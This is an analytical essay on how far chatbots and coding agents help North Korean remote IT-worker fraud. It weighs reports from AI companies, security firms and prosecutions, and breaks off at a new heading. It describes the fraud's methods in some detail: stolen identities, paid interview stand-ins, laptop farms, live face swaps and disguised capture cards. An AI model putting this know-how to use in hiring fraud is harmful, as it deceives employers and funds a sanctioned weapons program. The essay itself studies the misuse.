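# How much does AI help North Korean remote IT-worker fraud?

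## How the scheme works and what it achieved before chatbots

North Korea earns foreign currency by placing its citizens in remote IT jobs at companies abroad. The workers, most of them software developers, apply under false identities because United Nations sanctions bar member states from letting North Koreans work on their territory. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) estimates that they pass 85 to 90 percent of their pay to the government. They live mainly in China and Russia, with smaller numbers in Southeast Asia and Africa and others in North Korea. Most of those abroad answer to a bureau of the Munitions Industry Department, the party body that controls the country's nuclear weapons and missile development. That description comes from the U.S. State Department, Treasury Department and FBI's *Guidance on the Democratic People's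 Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2022), an advisory to employers issued six months before ChatGPT's release.

AI companies, security firms and governments agree that the workers now use AI to build identities, get through interviews and do their jobs. They disagree about how much it helps, which is impossible to judge without knowing what the scheme required and earned before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

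### One job from start to finish

In October 2021, a software company in Oregon hired a contractor who used the name of an American whom court papers call M.A. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of fourteen North Koreans describes that job in enough detail to serve as the main example here, and other cases fill the gaps. The fourteen ran or worked for two front companies, Yanbian Silverstar in China and Volasys Silverstar in Russia. The charges against them are allegations, not court findings.

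A worker first needs a real person's identity, and getting one takes money and documents but very little skill. The workers had M.A.'s stolen name, date of birth and Social Security number, and one of them kept a list of such details for 188 Americans. Some people sell the use of their identity, as a Belgian did for about $130. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian broker, managed as many as 871 "proxy" identities and sold ready-made accounts on job platforms and payment services, according to the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme* (2024). He pleaded guilty in 2025.

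The worker builds a persona around the name, meaning the résumé, photographs, identity papers and online profiles that an employer will look at. Silverstar's workers registered websites for fake companies, including "Baby Box Tech", and listed the companies as past employers. To get identity papers, workers altered scans in Photoshop or paid a forger. All of this takes decent written English, some graphic skill and a lot of time.

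The worker then applies directly, through a staffing firm, or by bidding for projects on freelance platforms. The 2022 advisory told platforms to watch for accounts that bid on many projects but win few. So workers were already bidding on many projects before chatbots could write cover letters for them.

To pass the interview, a worker also needs spoken English and a face that fits the persona. For the Oregon job, a second American, A.P., appeared on the call as M.A. The workers had been paying A.P. at least $100 an interview since 2019, and they coached their stand-ins during the interviews. A.P. was a facilitator, meaning someone outside North Korea who, knowingly or not, lends the workers an identity, address, bank account, face or internet connection. Four days after the company hired "M.A.", two workers agreed to pay A.P. about $1,000 a week to keep posing as M.A.

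Workers prefer real identities to invented ones because a background check on a real person's name tends to turn up a real record. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (the company's name for the workers' activity) describes how facilitators also help with online background-check services and how workers rehearse interview scripts that include a reason for having to work remotely. Some employers also require in-person checks. In a Georgia case, two facilitators took drug tests on the workers' behalf, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's November 2025 release, *Justice Department Announces Nationwide Actions to Combat Illicit North Korean Government Revenue*.

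The employer then ships a laptop, which has to go to an address in the country where the worker claims to live. A facilitator receives it, keeps it running and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad, so the employer sees a domestic connection. A home or office that holds these laptops is called a laptop farm. The best-known one belonged to Christina Chapman, who lived outside Phoenix, Arizona, and labeled each machine with its company and the identity used. Agents seized more than 90 laptops there in October 2023, and she had shipped 49 other devices abroad, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). A host needs no programming skill, only space for the laptops and a willingness to overlook what they are used for.

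The work requires programming ability, although not always the worker's own. Managers also hired freelancers of other nationalities, who usually did not know that their employer was North Korean. The quality of their work varied a lot. Some victim companies told Microsoft that these workers were among their most talented employees, while one Silverstar worker lost a job for poor performance after three and a half years.

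The last step is collecting the pay. The Oregon company paid about $59,000 over four months into an account that a Silverstar manager had opened with a Mexican identity document. The manager transferred funds to an account in M.A.'s name, which a worker had opened with a driver's license showing M.A.'s details and the worker's own photograph. The pay generally moved from accounts like these to banks in China. If A.P., the stand-in, received the agreed $1,000 a week, that took roughly 30 percent of the gross pay. Hosting cost far less, with Chapman receiving about 1 percent of what her network earned.

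The company ended the contract for the Oregon job in February 2022. A worker then demanded $10,000 not to publish its proprietary information, and when the company refused, he published it.

### Selection, training and English

North Korea did not staff this operation with amateurs. Schools such as Kumsong Academy in effect feed it: the state picks out strong pupils in secondary school and admits only the top students to its elite science and technology programs. About 30,000 students were studying information and communications technology at three leading universities when the U.S. State Department, Treasury Department and FBI wrote their advisory. Workers then received further training at regional research centers and abroad. (The AI company Anthropic argued in 2025 that AI had removed this training bottleneck.)

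English was a harder problem, and the teams mostly solved it by dividing the work. A team often included someone proficient in English or Chinese. Workers preferred text chat to video calls, and when a conversation might expose them, they used overseas contacts or hired freelancers to deal with customers. If they couldn't avoid a call, they could pay someone like A.P.

Silverstar's leader expected every worker to bring in at least $10,000 a month, and the companies ran "socialism competitions" with prizes for the top earners. In an interview for *North Korean agents pretending to be IT guys*, a Fortune investigation (Gerut, 2025), a former worker who uses the alias Kim Ji-min described a method that needed almost no technology. He advertised software projects on ordinary job and social networks, collected the details of the engineers who replied, and applied for jobs as them.

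### The record before November 2022

A UN panel of experts first reported on the workers in 2019 and suspected that the Munitions Industry Department had at least 1,000 of them abroad by then. The pandemic gave the scheme many more opportunities because employers got used to staff they never met.

Chapman's operation shows the scale the scheme had reached. It used 68 stolen identities to place workers at 309 American companies and two foreign ones, and brought in more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per employer. The employers included an aerospace manufacturer, a carmaker and a top-five television network. Nike, one of the victims, paid its worker about $75,000 over five months. The Record's *US offers $5 million for info on North Korean IT workers* cites the State Department as saying that Chapman helped the workers from October 2020 to October 2023, so about two of those three years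 came before ChatGPT.

Microsoft cites another widely circulated figure, the US government's finding that over 300 American companies unknowingly employed these workers between 2020 and 2022. These are probably the same companies as in the Chapman case, since the details match, including the attempts to get into two government agencies. Adding the two numbers together would very likely count the victims twice.

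The Georgia case is a cleaner baseline, though a small one, because it ran from September 2019 to November 2022, when chatbots could have played almost no part. Three Americans, one of them a serving soldier, lent their identities and hosted laptops, and the workers earned about $1.28 million in salaries.

Silverstar is the largest of these cases by revenue. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that at least 130 workers generated at least $88 million between April 2017 and March 2023. The indictment describes seven individual hires, all of which predate ChatGPT. The shortest job lasted 15 days and the longest about three and a half years, with a median of around six months. One ended because somebody had logged in from China, another because the worker was secretly subcontracting. Only one of the seven employers is on record as ending a job because the worker was North Korean, which it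 learned from the FBI. Prosecutors selected these seven jobs, so they are a poor sample, but they are among the few with known start and end dates.

Before chatbots, the scheme could already get workers into Fortune 500 companies, and keep some of them there for years, with Photoshop, paid stand-ins and a spare room full of laptops. That record is evidence against any claim that AI made the fraud possible. Whether AI has made the fraud bigger is a separate question, and the first difficulty in answering it is with the totals.

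### How many workers, and how much money

Most of the evidence here comes from two recent official sources. The first is *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments that took up sanctions monitoring after the UN panel disbanded. Its figures for individual pay appear in *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), a review by 38 North, a North Korea research outlet. The second is a U.S. Department of the Treasury press release, *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* (March 12, 2026).

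| Maker of the estimate | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel, in the advisory by the U.S. State Department, Treasury Department and FBI | 2020 | At least 1,000 workers abroad by 2019 |
| U.S. State Department, Treasury Department and FBI | May 2022 | Thousands of workers, abroad and in North Korea |
| UN panel, in Gerut | 2024 | $250 million to $600 million a year |
| FBI, in Gerut | October 2025 | Hundreds of millions to $1 billion over five years |
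| Roger Grimes of the security firm KnowBe4, in Gerut | October 2025 | 1,000 to 10,000 fake employees worldwide |
| Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team | October 2025 | 1,000 to 1,500 workers in China, the overwhelming majority of the total |
| The same team, in 38 North | October 2025 | Typical earnings of $3,500 to $10,000 a month per worker |
| U.S. Department of the Treasury | March 2026 | Nearly $800 million in 2024 |

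These estimates conflict. The FBI's highest estimate works out to $200 million a year, which is less than the UN panel's lowest. The Treasury's figure for 2024 alone is four fifths of the FBI's maximum for five years. The Treasury published no method or range with its figure.

The headcounts make the $800 million figure even harder to explain. If 1,500 workers in China each earned $10,000 a month, they would bring in $180 million a year. Reaching $800 million would take about 6,700 workers at that rate, or about 19,000 at $3,500 a month. The top of the pay range looks reasonable, since Silverstar's alleged revenue averages roughly $9,400 per worker per month if all 130 worked the full six years. Workers inside North Korea, a few very high earners, and extortion might account for part of the gap, but no public source shows the calculation.

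Some of the estimates also count different things. Gross pay differs from the amount the regime keeps, and the number of fake employees differs from the number of workers, because one worker can pose as several employees. Grimes told Gerut about a company that thought it had hired three people but had hired only one. The "hundreds of millions a year" that officials quote is probably the right order of magnitude, but it is far too imprecise to show a trend. The agencies' estimates differ so much that revenue could have doubled after 2022 without the increase being visible in them.

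### What "uplift" would have to mean

Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than without it. For this scheme, it breaks down into quantities that are measurable in principle: the number of workers, the applications each one sends, the share that succeed, the jobs each worker holds at once, and the time before an employer discovers the fraud.

Several of these are tied together by simple arithmetic. If jobs end only when employers discover the fraud, then over a long enough period:

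jobs held at once = applications per month × share that succeed × months each job lasts

In a hypothetical example, a worker who sends 100 applications a month, succeeds with one in 200 and keeps each job for six months will hold three jobs at a time. If AI doubles his applications, he will hold six, provided that he can do the work or pay others to do it and that employers facing twice as many polished résumés do not become twice as selective. If employers also learn to spot him in three months instead of six, he will be back to three jobs.

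A list of the ways workers use AI is therefore weak evidence of how much it helps them. Since 2024, Microsoft has observed workers using AI to put their own faces on stolen documents and clean up the grammar in résumés, and trying out voice changers. That is good evidence that the workers find the tools useful, but they had earlier got much of the same help from Photoshop, the teammate with good English and the $100 stand-in. Nor does it show how many more applications they sent, how many more succeeded, or how much longer they kept the jobs. Counts of discovered workers are also hard to interpret, because they rise both when there are more workers and when employers look harder.

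The data needed to show how much AI helps probably exist. Silverstar's managers tracked each worker's interviews, jobs obtained, revenue and recruited Americans, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In October 2024, Microsoft found a public repository containing a sheet that tracked work done and payments received. Comparing such records for the same teams before and after 2022 would come much closer to measuring AI's effect than any list of the tools they use.

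## The case that AI now supplies the skill

The boldest claim about AI's role comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), which describes how North Korean IT workers used Claude, the company's AI model, to get and keep jobs at technology companies. Anthropic, which could see what some of the workers typed, concluded that they could not do the jobs without Claude. If that is right, AI lets North Korea fill engineering posts with people who are not engineers, in addition to saving the workers time.

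### What Anthropic found

The company started with accounts that public reporting had exposed, then found more through leads that other organizations shared privately. The account holders used Claude at every step. To get hired, they used it to invent careers and project histories for their personas, tailor résumés to job adverts, rehearse interview answers and help them during coding tests. Once hired, they used it to write code, respond to reviewers' comments and draft messages to colleagues.

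Programming made up 90 percent of the activity: 61 percent was frontend development (the parts of a website or app that users see), 26 percent was scripting and general programming, and 3 percent was backend work (which runs on servers out of the user's sight). The other 10 percent was interview preparation. Anthropic estimated that about 80 percent of the use was consistent with active employment, so roughly a tenth of all use was probably programming for some other purpose, such as a coding test or a portfolio.

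The workers used Claude mainly to do their jobs, rather than to write cover letters that would help them get hired, and it apparently worked well enough that employers kept paying them. According to Anthropic, they could not build basic frontend components without step-by-step guidance, fix routine bugs alone or write a professional email. Anthropic's sample prompts include questions about how to use Outlook and what the emoticon "^_^" means.

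Anthropic concluded from this that AI had "effectively removed" a limit on how many workers North Korea could deploy. In its account, the country had probably been able to deploy only as many as it could put through years of training. Anthropic also said that each worker could now probably hold several jobs at once that would have been impossible without AI.

The argument holds even if some workers are competent, as long as Claude can lift a mediocre one to the level at which an employer keeps paying him. That level may not be high, since the Silverstar worker who lost his job for poor performance had lasted three and a half years. A remote employer mostly judges the code and messages a worker sends, and a model can produce both.

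### What the logs leave out

Anthropic sees only what people type into Claude, so a worker who writes most of his code himself and asks for help with the rest can look just like one who asks for help with everything. It is also hard to tell who is typing, because the workers operate in teams and pass some work to freelancers. The person who asks Claude to explain a colleague's message about a picnic may not be the person who writes the code.

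Asking AI for help doesn't prove that a worker lacks the skill either. CrowdStrike, a security firm that also thinks the workers need AI, concedes that an average employee may use it in a similar way. One of Anthropic's sample prompts is a request for help setting up Kafka, a system for moving streams of data, on Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines. The prompt's English is clumsy, but many competent engineers would have to look up how to do this.

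In any case, the prompts are simulated, so they illustrate the conclusion without supporting it. Anthropic described the number of accounts only as large, although the same report gives the number of victims in an extortion campaign (17) and the number of accounts in a different North Korean operation (four). The percentages describe activity, so a few heavy users could account for most of it. And since the search began with workers who had already been exposed, it may have picked up the careless or less able ones.

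Anthropic's wording also gets firmer. The workers "appear unable" to do basic technical tasks in the full report's opening summary, but "cannot" do them a few pages later. In the shorter public statement, AI "has eliminated" the training constraint. The full report attributes the claim that the workers held jobs at Fortune 500 companies to unspecified "public reporting", while the shorter statement presents it as Anthropic's own finding. The logs may well show real tasks for real employers, but Anthropic published no confirmation from any employer that a particular Claude user worked there or did the job well.

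Showing that these workers depend on AI would require comparing them with other people, most obviously ordinary remote frontend developers who claim similar experience. If those developers ask Claude similarly basic questions, the finding reflects how people programmed in 2025 and has little to do with North Korea.

A better comparison would follow the same worker with and without AI. Anthropic came close to running that experiment when it banned the accounts. Workers who could not do the job without Claude should have stopped producing code that week, and their employers' records of code submissions would show it, unless the workers had switched to another company's model. An employer that had kept one of these workers since before November 2022 could also compare his early code with his later code. Anthropic reported neither comparison, so its evidence establishes that the workers used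 Claude heavily, but it is still a plausible guess that they could not work without it.

### Were the workers skilled or not?

In June 2025, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft described the same workforce as "highly skilled", which matched praise it had heard from some victims. The two companies' accounts are mostly compatible, though they appear to contradict each other directly.

Employers judge developers by their output, so a manager who praised a developer in 2025 may have been praising work done by Claude, or by a freelancer to whom the developer had passed the task. Microsoft did not say how many employers gave such praise or when the workers were employed. Praise for work done before late 2022 would count against the idea that North Korea lacked skilled people, while praise for later work would be consistent with everything Anthropic claims. Neither company tested what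 a worker could do without help from AI or other people.

Both descriptions could also be accurate for different people, since the quality of the work already varied a lot before chatbots. The two companies were likely to notice different parts of that range. Anthropic sees people when they ask for help, while an employer that has just learned it hired a North Korean is more likely to mention that he was brilliant than that he was average.

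Anthropic's thesis requires that North Korea now deploys people it would once have rejected, which would be a change in the workforce rather than ordinary variation within it. The company offered no direct evidence of such a change and did not report where any of the account holders had trained.

The bottleneck argument also fits poorly with the number of students North Korea trains. If a degree takes four or five years, the 30,000 technology students in the 2022 US advisory would yield 6,000 to 7,500 graduates a year. Even if only one in five were good enough, a single year's graduates could replace all 1,000 to 1,500 workers whom the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team counted in China. A shortage of trained programmers therefore probably didn't keep the scheme small. It was more likely limited by competing demands from the rest of the state, a shortage of workers with good English,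 and the number of identities and facilitators the teams could find.

Anthropic's case is strongest on English. CrowdStrike's investigators, who had access to victims' systems, also concluded that the workers are not fluent. They found workers using AI to draft and translate emails, and chatbots to answer instant messages. Teams used to rely on a proficient colleague for this, who could cover only so many conversations. AI eases that constraint by helping every worker at once, but this help with English is far from a substitute for an engineering degree.

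### What CrowdStrike counted

If AI removed a constraint, the scheme should have grown. People usually cite a figure from CrowdStrike's *2025 Threat Hunting Report* (2025) as evidence that it did. CrowdStrike counted more than 320 companies infiltrated between July 2024 and June 2025 by Famous Chollima, its name for a North Korean group to which it attributes IT-worker fraud. That was 220 percent more than the year before, which implies an earlier count of about 100.

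CrowdStrike's threat hunters look for intruders in its customers' systems. The body of the report describes the 320 as incidents they investigated in which the group's workers had obtained jobs as remote software developers. The figure therefore counts only the cases one security firm came across and is not an estimate of the whole scheme.

The increase is still too big to dismiss as the result of CrowdStrike gaining customers or hunting harder in general. Those changes should have sharply raised its other counts too, but total hands-on intrusions rose by only 27 percent. After adjusting for that rise, the North Korean count still grew about two and a half times. Either many more workers were getting hired, or CrowdStrike and its customers had become much better at spotting this group in particular.

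Better detection probably explains much of the rise in CrowdStrike's count. Its implied count for the whole group in 2023–24 was about 100 companies, no higher than the yearly average for Christina Chapman's network alone. CrowdStrike must have been seeing only a small part of the scheme in its baseline year, so its count could have risen a lot even if the scheme hadn't grown.

The comparison is also a poor test of AI's effect because both years fall after ChatGPT's release, so neither provides a baseline without AI. Better models, or more workers using them, could still explain a rise between the two years.

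CrowdStrike nevertheless wrote that the group achieved its growth by using generative AI at every stage of hiring and employment. As evidence, it cites workers' use of AI at each stage, drawing on its own investigations and on information from Google and OpenAI. It acknowledges that some of the technical details are speculative. Its estimate that workers probably hold three or four jobs at once and need AI to keep up with them is more useful, because jobs per worker should rise if Anthropic is right. Without a matching estimate from before 2022, though, it is unclear whether three or four is an increase.

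CrowdStrike's later figures don't settle the matter. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), Famous Chollima's activity doubled in 2025, but half of that year already falls within the earlier count, so multiplying the two increases would count some of the growth twice. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) also describes the group breaking into cryptocurrency and blockchain companies through AI-centered programming tools, and a rise in hacking would increase "activity" even if the number of fraudulent employees stayed flat.

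### Other reasons for growth

Better detection is the most serious alternative explanation to AI. By June 2025, Microsoft had built a machine-learning system that flags suspect accounts in customers' systems for its analysts to check, and had suspended 3,000 consumer email accounts that the workers had created. Systems like this raise the count by finding workers who were already there. Publicity also raises the count. In January 2025, halfway through CrowdStrike's year, the US Justice Department released an indictment over a scheme that had reached at least 64 American companies since 2018. Employers who read about such cases had a reason to check their own staff and to call in a firm like CrowdStrike.

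Remote hiring explains less of the increase. The shift to remote work during the pandemic helped the scheme a great deal, but it was over before CrowdStrike's baseline year began in July 2023, so it helped the workers in both of the years being compared. Remote hiring could explain a tripling only if it had made another large jump after that date.

The workers also began seeking jobs in new countries. Google's threat analysts described their expansion into Europe in April 2025, and CrowdStrike now lists Famous Chollima among the most prevalent groups in all nine regions it maps, including Western and Southern Europe, although that listing also covers the group's hacking. Employers who have heard fewer warnings are easier to fool and slower to notice. A team could therefore win more jobs and keep them longer by applying in new countries, even with the same tools.

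However, AI may have helped with that move by handling languages the teams had never studied. Researchers could test this by comparing Britain and Ireland, where the workers' existing English would be enough, with countries where employers expect German or Italian. If translation tools drove the expansion, the German- and Italian-speaking countries should account for much more of it than the workers' own language skills would allow.

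The workers' spread into other occupations fits Anthropic's argument better. In August 2026, the security firm Huntress reported that they were applying for jobs in healthcare, sales and marketing. A computer science degree from Pyongyang does little to prepare someone to sell to Americans, so a worker who applies for such a job is presumably relying on AI, a stand-in or luck. But these were only applications, and AI makes each one take so little effort that a worker can apply for jobs he has no real chance of getting or keeping. Sales work in particular involves constant live conversation, which these workers have always tried to avoid. Evidence that they had held such jobs for several months would be much stronger.

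Older methods still contribute. CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* (2026) attributes the group's recent remote jobs to a combination of AI-enhanced personas and US front companies.

Most of the evidence above dates from 2025, and coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so my reading of it may be out of date.

### What stronger coding agents change

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of its cases involves North Korean IT workers. This is only weak evidence that these workers have stopped using Claude, because the company picked cases for being notable and new, and by 2026 this scheme was neither.

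The report's division of uplift into speed, scale and depth is still useful here. In this fraud, speed would mean finishing the same tasks sooner, scale would mean more workers or more jobs for each, and depth would mean workers doing tasks they previously could not do. Anthropic's 2025 claim about people who cannot code concerns depth, but it rests on logs with nothing to compare them to. CrowdStrike's count is about scale, but it mixes growth in the scheme with growth in what CrowdStrike could see.

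The 2026 cases make the claim about depth more believable than it was a year earlier. One user, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. Someone who knew no Arabic spent several days trying to recruit informants in Syria, using Claude to write messages in the local dialect and translate replies as they came in. A weapons group in Yemen ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

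All of this is harder than building web pages for a startup. It relies on coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code across a whole project with little supervision. CrowdStrike's objection that AI-generated code still required significant human expertise was reasonable in 2025, but it is now much weaker for the routine frontend work that dominated the North Korean accounts.

But many of these users were not beginners. Anthropic noted that the weapons developers already had expertise in the hardware they were writing software for. Their cases are better evidence that AI lets one capable person do the work of a team than that it gives a novice the skill of an expert. This suggests that AI helps North Korea by letting trained workers hold more jobs. For example, a worker who could win six jobs but had time for only three could now do all six.

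Employers and honest applicants have the same AI agents, which works against the scheme. A company that can get a web page from an agent has less reason to pay a remote contractor for one, and work of roughly that kind made up 61 percent of the workers' Claude use. Once every applicant can submit good code, it is no longer much of an advantage, and employers have to choose on other grounds, such as how someone comes across in a live conversation.

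In a dating-app fraud among the 2026 cases, a studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio still recruited and mixed in real people, about one for every three AI personas, because users wanted live video calls and Claude could not appear on them.

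## The case that AI speeds up a scheme that depends on people

North Korea's teams divide their labor much as the dating studio did. AI does a lot of the writing, while paid helpers supply real names, home addresses and sometimes faces. This supports the view that AI makes familiar steps quicker and cheaper, but that a team can still hold only as many jobs as its stolen identities and helpers allow. That is a more modest view of AI's role than Anthropic's claim that the workers depend on it.

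This case is an interpretation of findings that several companies and agencies published for other purposes. If AI mainly saves time, teams should keep recruiting helpers even as the tools improve, whereas they should need fewer if AI is replacing the helpers.

### What the AI companies saw

In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), Google reported that North Korean users had used its Gemini model to draft cover letters and research jobs. It judged that Gemini had mostly brought productivity gains.

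OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) describes dozens of accounts whose users generated résumés, cover letters and online profiles, often for a particular job listing. They also invented other personas to act as references. During interviews they generated answers to technical questions, and after apparently getting hired they used the models to write code and messages to colleagues.

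Fake companies, coached stand-ins and hired freelancers served most of these purposes in the earlier cases, before chatbots. ChatGPT provided all of that help in one place at very little cost.

Two of the requests show what ChatGPT could not supply. Some users asked for cover stories to explain why they avoided video calls. They would hardly have needed these if they could fake a convincing face and voice on demand. Others asked for social media posts recruiting people to host laptops or lend their identities for background checks.

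By June 2025, the teams were automating some of the application work while also paying people to help with it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes users who ran scripts to generate many résumés with consistent work histories and looked into building tools to track their applications. OpenAI distinguished these core operators from a second group, probably contractors, who used ChatGPT to complete applications and write messages asking about their pay. Some signs pointed to people in Africa posing as applicants.

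OpenAI could not determine the location or nationality of any of these users. They behaved like the North Korean workers described in public reports, but some may have been other fraudsters. OpenAI also could not assess how well the operations worked, so its findings show that applications took less effort to produce, but not that more of them led to jobs.

None of the seven case studies in OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, concerns IT workers. This is weak evidence about whether the workers had left, as is the same gap in Anthropic's September 2026 report. But OpenAI drew a relevant lesson from the scams and influence campaigns it covered. AI-generated content did not seem to decide which ones succeeded, and the popularity of the accounts that posted it mattered more.

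Hiring fraud may work similarly. According to the FBI, workers pay to use helpers' own social media and professional networking accounts, many of which have years of genuine activity. A chatbot can write a good profile in a minute, but it can't produce that history.

Microsoft also reported in March 2026 that AI was helping Jasper Sleet and two other North Korean groups create personas for particular jobs faster, according to *Microsoft warns North Korean threat groups are scaling up fake worker schemes*, an article on the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. Jasper Sleet used AI to study listings on the freelance platform Upwork and work out which skills a persona should have.

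Microsoft added that it had not yet seen any malicious group use AI agents on a large scale, mainly because the agents were unreliable. But by September, Anthropic had documented a weapons group running several copies of Claude at once, so an IT-worker team could plausibly automate much more now than it could in March.

### Faces and voices

The job interview is the best test of whether AI can replace a helper. In June 2025, Microsoft said that workers who combined AI voice and video might be able to do interviews themselves instead of relying on stand-ins. Microsoft had not itself seen anyone do this. It had seen altered photographs and trials of voice-changing software, which fell well short of that.

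A beginner could already manage the video half of that combination. In *False Face* (2025), Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reported that a researcher with no experience of image manipulation, using a five-year-old computer, needed little more than an hour to create a false identity with a live face swap. The test shows that the tool was available, but an applicant also has to keep up the pretense while answering an interviewer's questions in English.

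Workers have tried face swaps in real interviews. The FBI notice *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (January 2025) reports that the bureau had observed them using AI and face swaps on video calls. *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams* (2025), from the identity-software company Okta, describes recordings of live face swaps by applicants whom the company strongly suspected of being North Korean personas. CrowdStrike's investigators saw workers search for face-swapping applications and pay premium prices for them, according to Fortune (2025), and the firm judged it "very likely" that they used such tools in interviews.

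These observations are compatible with Microsoft's, because the FBI and Okta described altered faces, while Microsoft had not seen an altered face and an AI voice together. Microsoft was also working largely from accounts, files and sign-ins, whereas employers held the interviews. So there is good evidence that some workers have used live face swaps, but we don't know how often they do it or how often it gets them the job.

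The evidence on voice tools is thinner. As of February 2025, OpenAI had not seen the suspected workers use its speech-to-speech tools. A year later, CyberScoop reported that Microsoft included real-time voice modulation among the techniques significantly improving malicious groups' operations, but this referred to such groups in general, not specifically to the IT workers. Voice modulation also doesn't make the speaker fluent. A worker can read out a chatbot's answers, but he still has to understand the question and respond without an awkward delay.

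*North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the security firm Nisos infiltrated a cell that used both AI interviews and an American laptop farm. Even if AI handled the interviews, the cell still needed a person to keep the employer's laptop in their home.

From May 2026, CrowdStrike also noticed the workers disguising video capture cards, which take in video from another source, as ordinary webcams (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). That would suit a face swap, but it would equally suit a worker sending unaltered video of himself from abroad to a laptop in Texas.

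Microsoft's prediction has not come true so far. In October 2026, more than a year after Microsoft made it, the FBI reported that workers were paying Americans to appear on camera and take part in interviews and meetings. Some teams may well have replaced their stand-ins with software, but others still use them.

### Why teams still pay people

US government statements have mentioned AI since at least May 2024, when the FBI listed helping to buy and fund AI models among the services American facilitators provided to the workers. At that point, some workers needed a facilitator even to get access to AI.

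The January 2025 notice then added face swaps. The United States and ten allied countries issued a joint alert on July 31, 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). By then, AI had become part of the general description of the scheme. The governments wrote in the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) that workers were using AI to hide their identities and expand their activities.

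In the alert, the governments also told employers to look for unnatural phrases that suggest bad machine translation, but cautioned that language models may let North Koreans write convincing profiles in a second language. This helps the workers in addition to saving them time, because employers who relied on clumsy English to spot them will now miss some.

But the same governments reported that workers were increasingly likely to use other people to open accounts, attend interviews and even meet clients in person. In a notice of October 13, 2026 that focused on facilitators, the FBI reported that dozens of teams were hiring Americans and others for a wider range of tasks, including submitting fingerprints. Facilitators also made threats in person against companies that had removed the workers' accounts, according to a passage quoted in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible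 for $3 million* (Greig, 2026). A better language model doesn't reduce the need for any of these services.

The emphasis on recruitment in these notices is an imperfect guide to what matters most in the scheme, because the FBI was partly addressing Americans whom the workers might recruit. Its explanation for the trend is more informative. The FBI wrote that teams use paid facilitators to evade improved detection, withstand law enforcement and hold more jobs at once.

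The first of those reasons complicates the argument that AI can't replace people. Teams may be hiring stand-ins partly because employers have become better at spotting manipulated video. If employers stopped checking for it, AI might take over more of the work.

Teams also increasingly win a job and then pay a freelancer a fraction of the salary to do it, usually someone in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or a neighboring country. Other freelancers in South Asia and West Africa apply by hand to as many openings as they can, or do the interviews. Heiner, a researcher with the Security Alliance, a group that investigates such threats, also found workers recruiting both knowing and unknowing collaborators outside North Korea to expand, which Heiner described as a significant shift in strategy.

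Subcontracting is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI now supplies the skill. Routine programming and job applications are among the tasks AI does best, so a team that could leave them to a chatbot would have little reason to share the salary with freelancers. One explanation is that the freelancers use AI too, as the probable contractors in OpenAI's June 2025 case did. The team would then be paying them for their time and attention, and to answer when a colleague calls. English is an official language in Pakistan, India and Nigeria, so freelancers there can often speak it fluently, which many North Korean workers cannot.

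Another explanation is that some hiring sites can recognize automated applications, which would make it worth paying people to apply by hand. Neither explanation has direct evidence. The practice also predates chatbots, and the FBI did not quantify its growth.

### The October 2026 prosecutions

The FBI issued its notice alongside cases that show how the scheme relies on people. In late September, agents searched more than 40 known or suspected laptop farms in Texas homes. They seized about 187 devices, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker* (2026).

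That averages fewer than five devices per home, compared with more than 90 laptops at Christina Chapman's house in 2023. The comparison is rough, because the 187 devices were not all laptops and some of the homes were only suspected farms, but it fits the FBI's observation that teams now spread their laptops over more farms so that one raid does less damage. At five per home, a team would need 18 hosts for the 90 laptops Chapman hosted alone. Law enforcement has therefore increased the number of helpers the scheme needs for each job, even if AI has sped up other parts of it.

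Prosecutors in Ohio also charged 14 people, including two Americans whom agents arrested. They allege that the group held jobs at more than 70 companies from 2019 through 2025 and collected about $3 million, Otto reported. That is roughly $43,000 per company, compared with $55,000 in Chapman's case. The period begins well before ChatGPT and the total isn't broken down by year, so the total doesn't show whether AI raised or lowered the group's income.

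The Americans' alleged roles would have been familiar in 2019. Michael James Bostelle provided his name and a fraudulent driver's license so that a worker could get a job. Juan Cecilio Pena Carrillo hosted laptops at home under various names and received about $190,000 from five employers. Prosecutors named a third man, Trey Michael Nolte, as a co-conspirator but did not charge him. He allegedly kept about two dozen laptops online and moved more than $320,000 through accounts in false names.

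The Justice Department did not answer when Greig asked whether the Ohio charges and the Texas searches were connected, so the $3 million may not be what the Texas homes earned.

Court cases will tend to make AI look marginal compared with human helpers. American agents can search a helper's house in Texas and follow payments through a bank, but the worker using a chatbot is usually in China or Russia, and prosecutors can prove identity theft without showing whether AI wrote the résumé. AI companies have the opposite bias, because they see the prompts but rarely see what the helpers do. So although the cases are good evidence that the scheme still needs people, they are a poor measure of how much AI contributes.

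### How AI could let a team use more people

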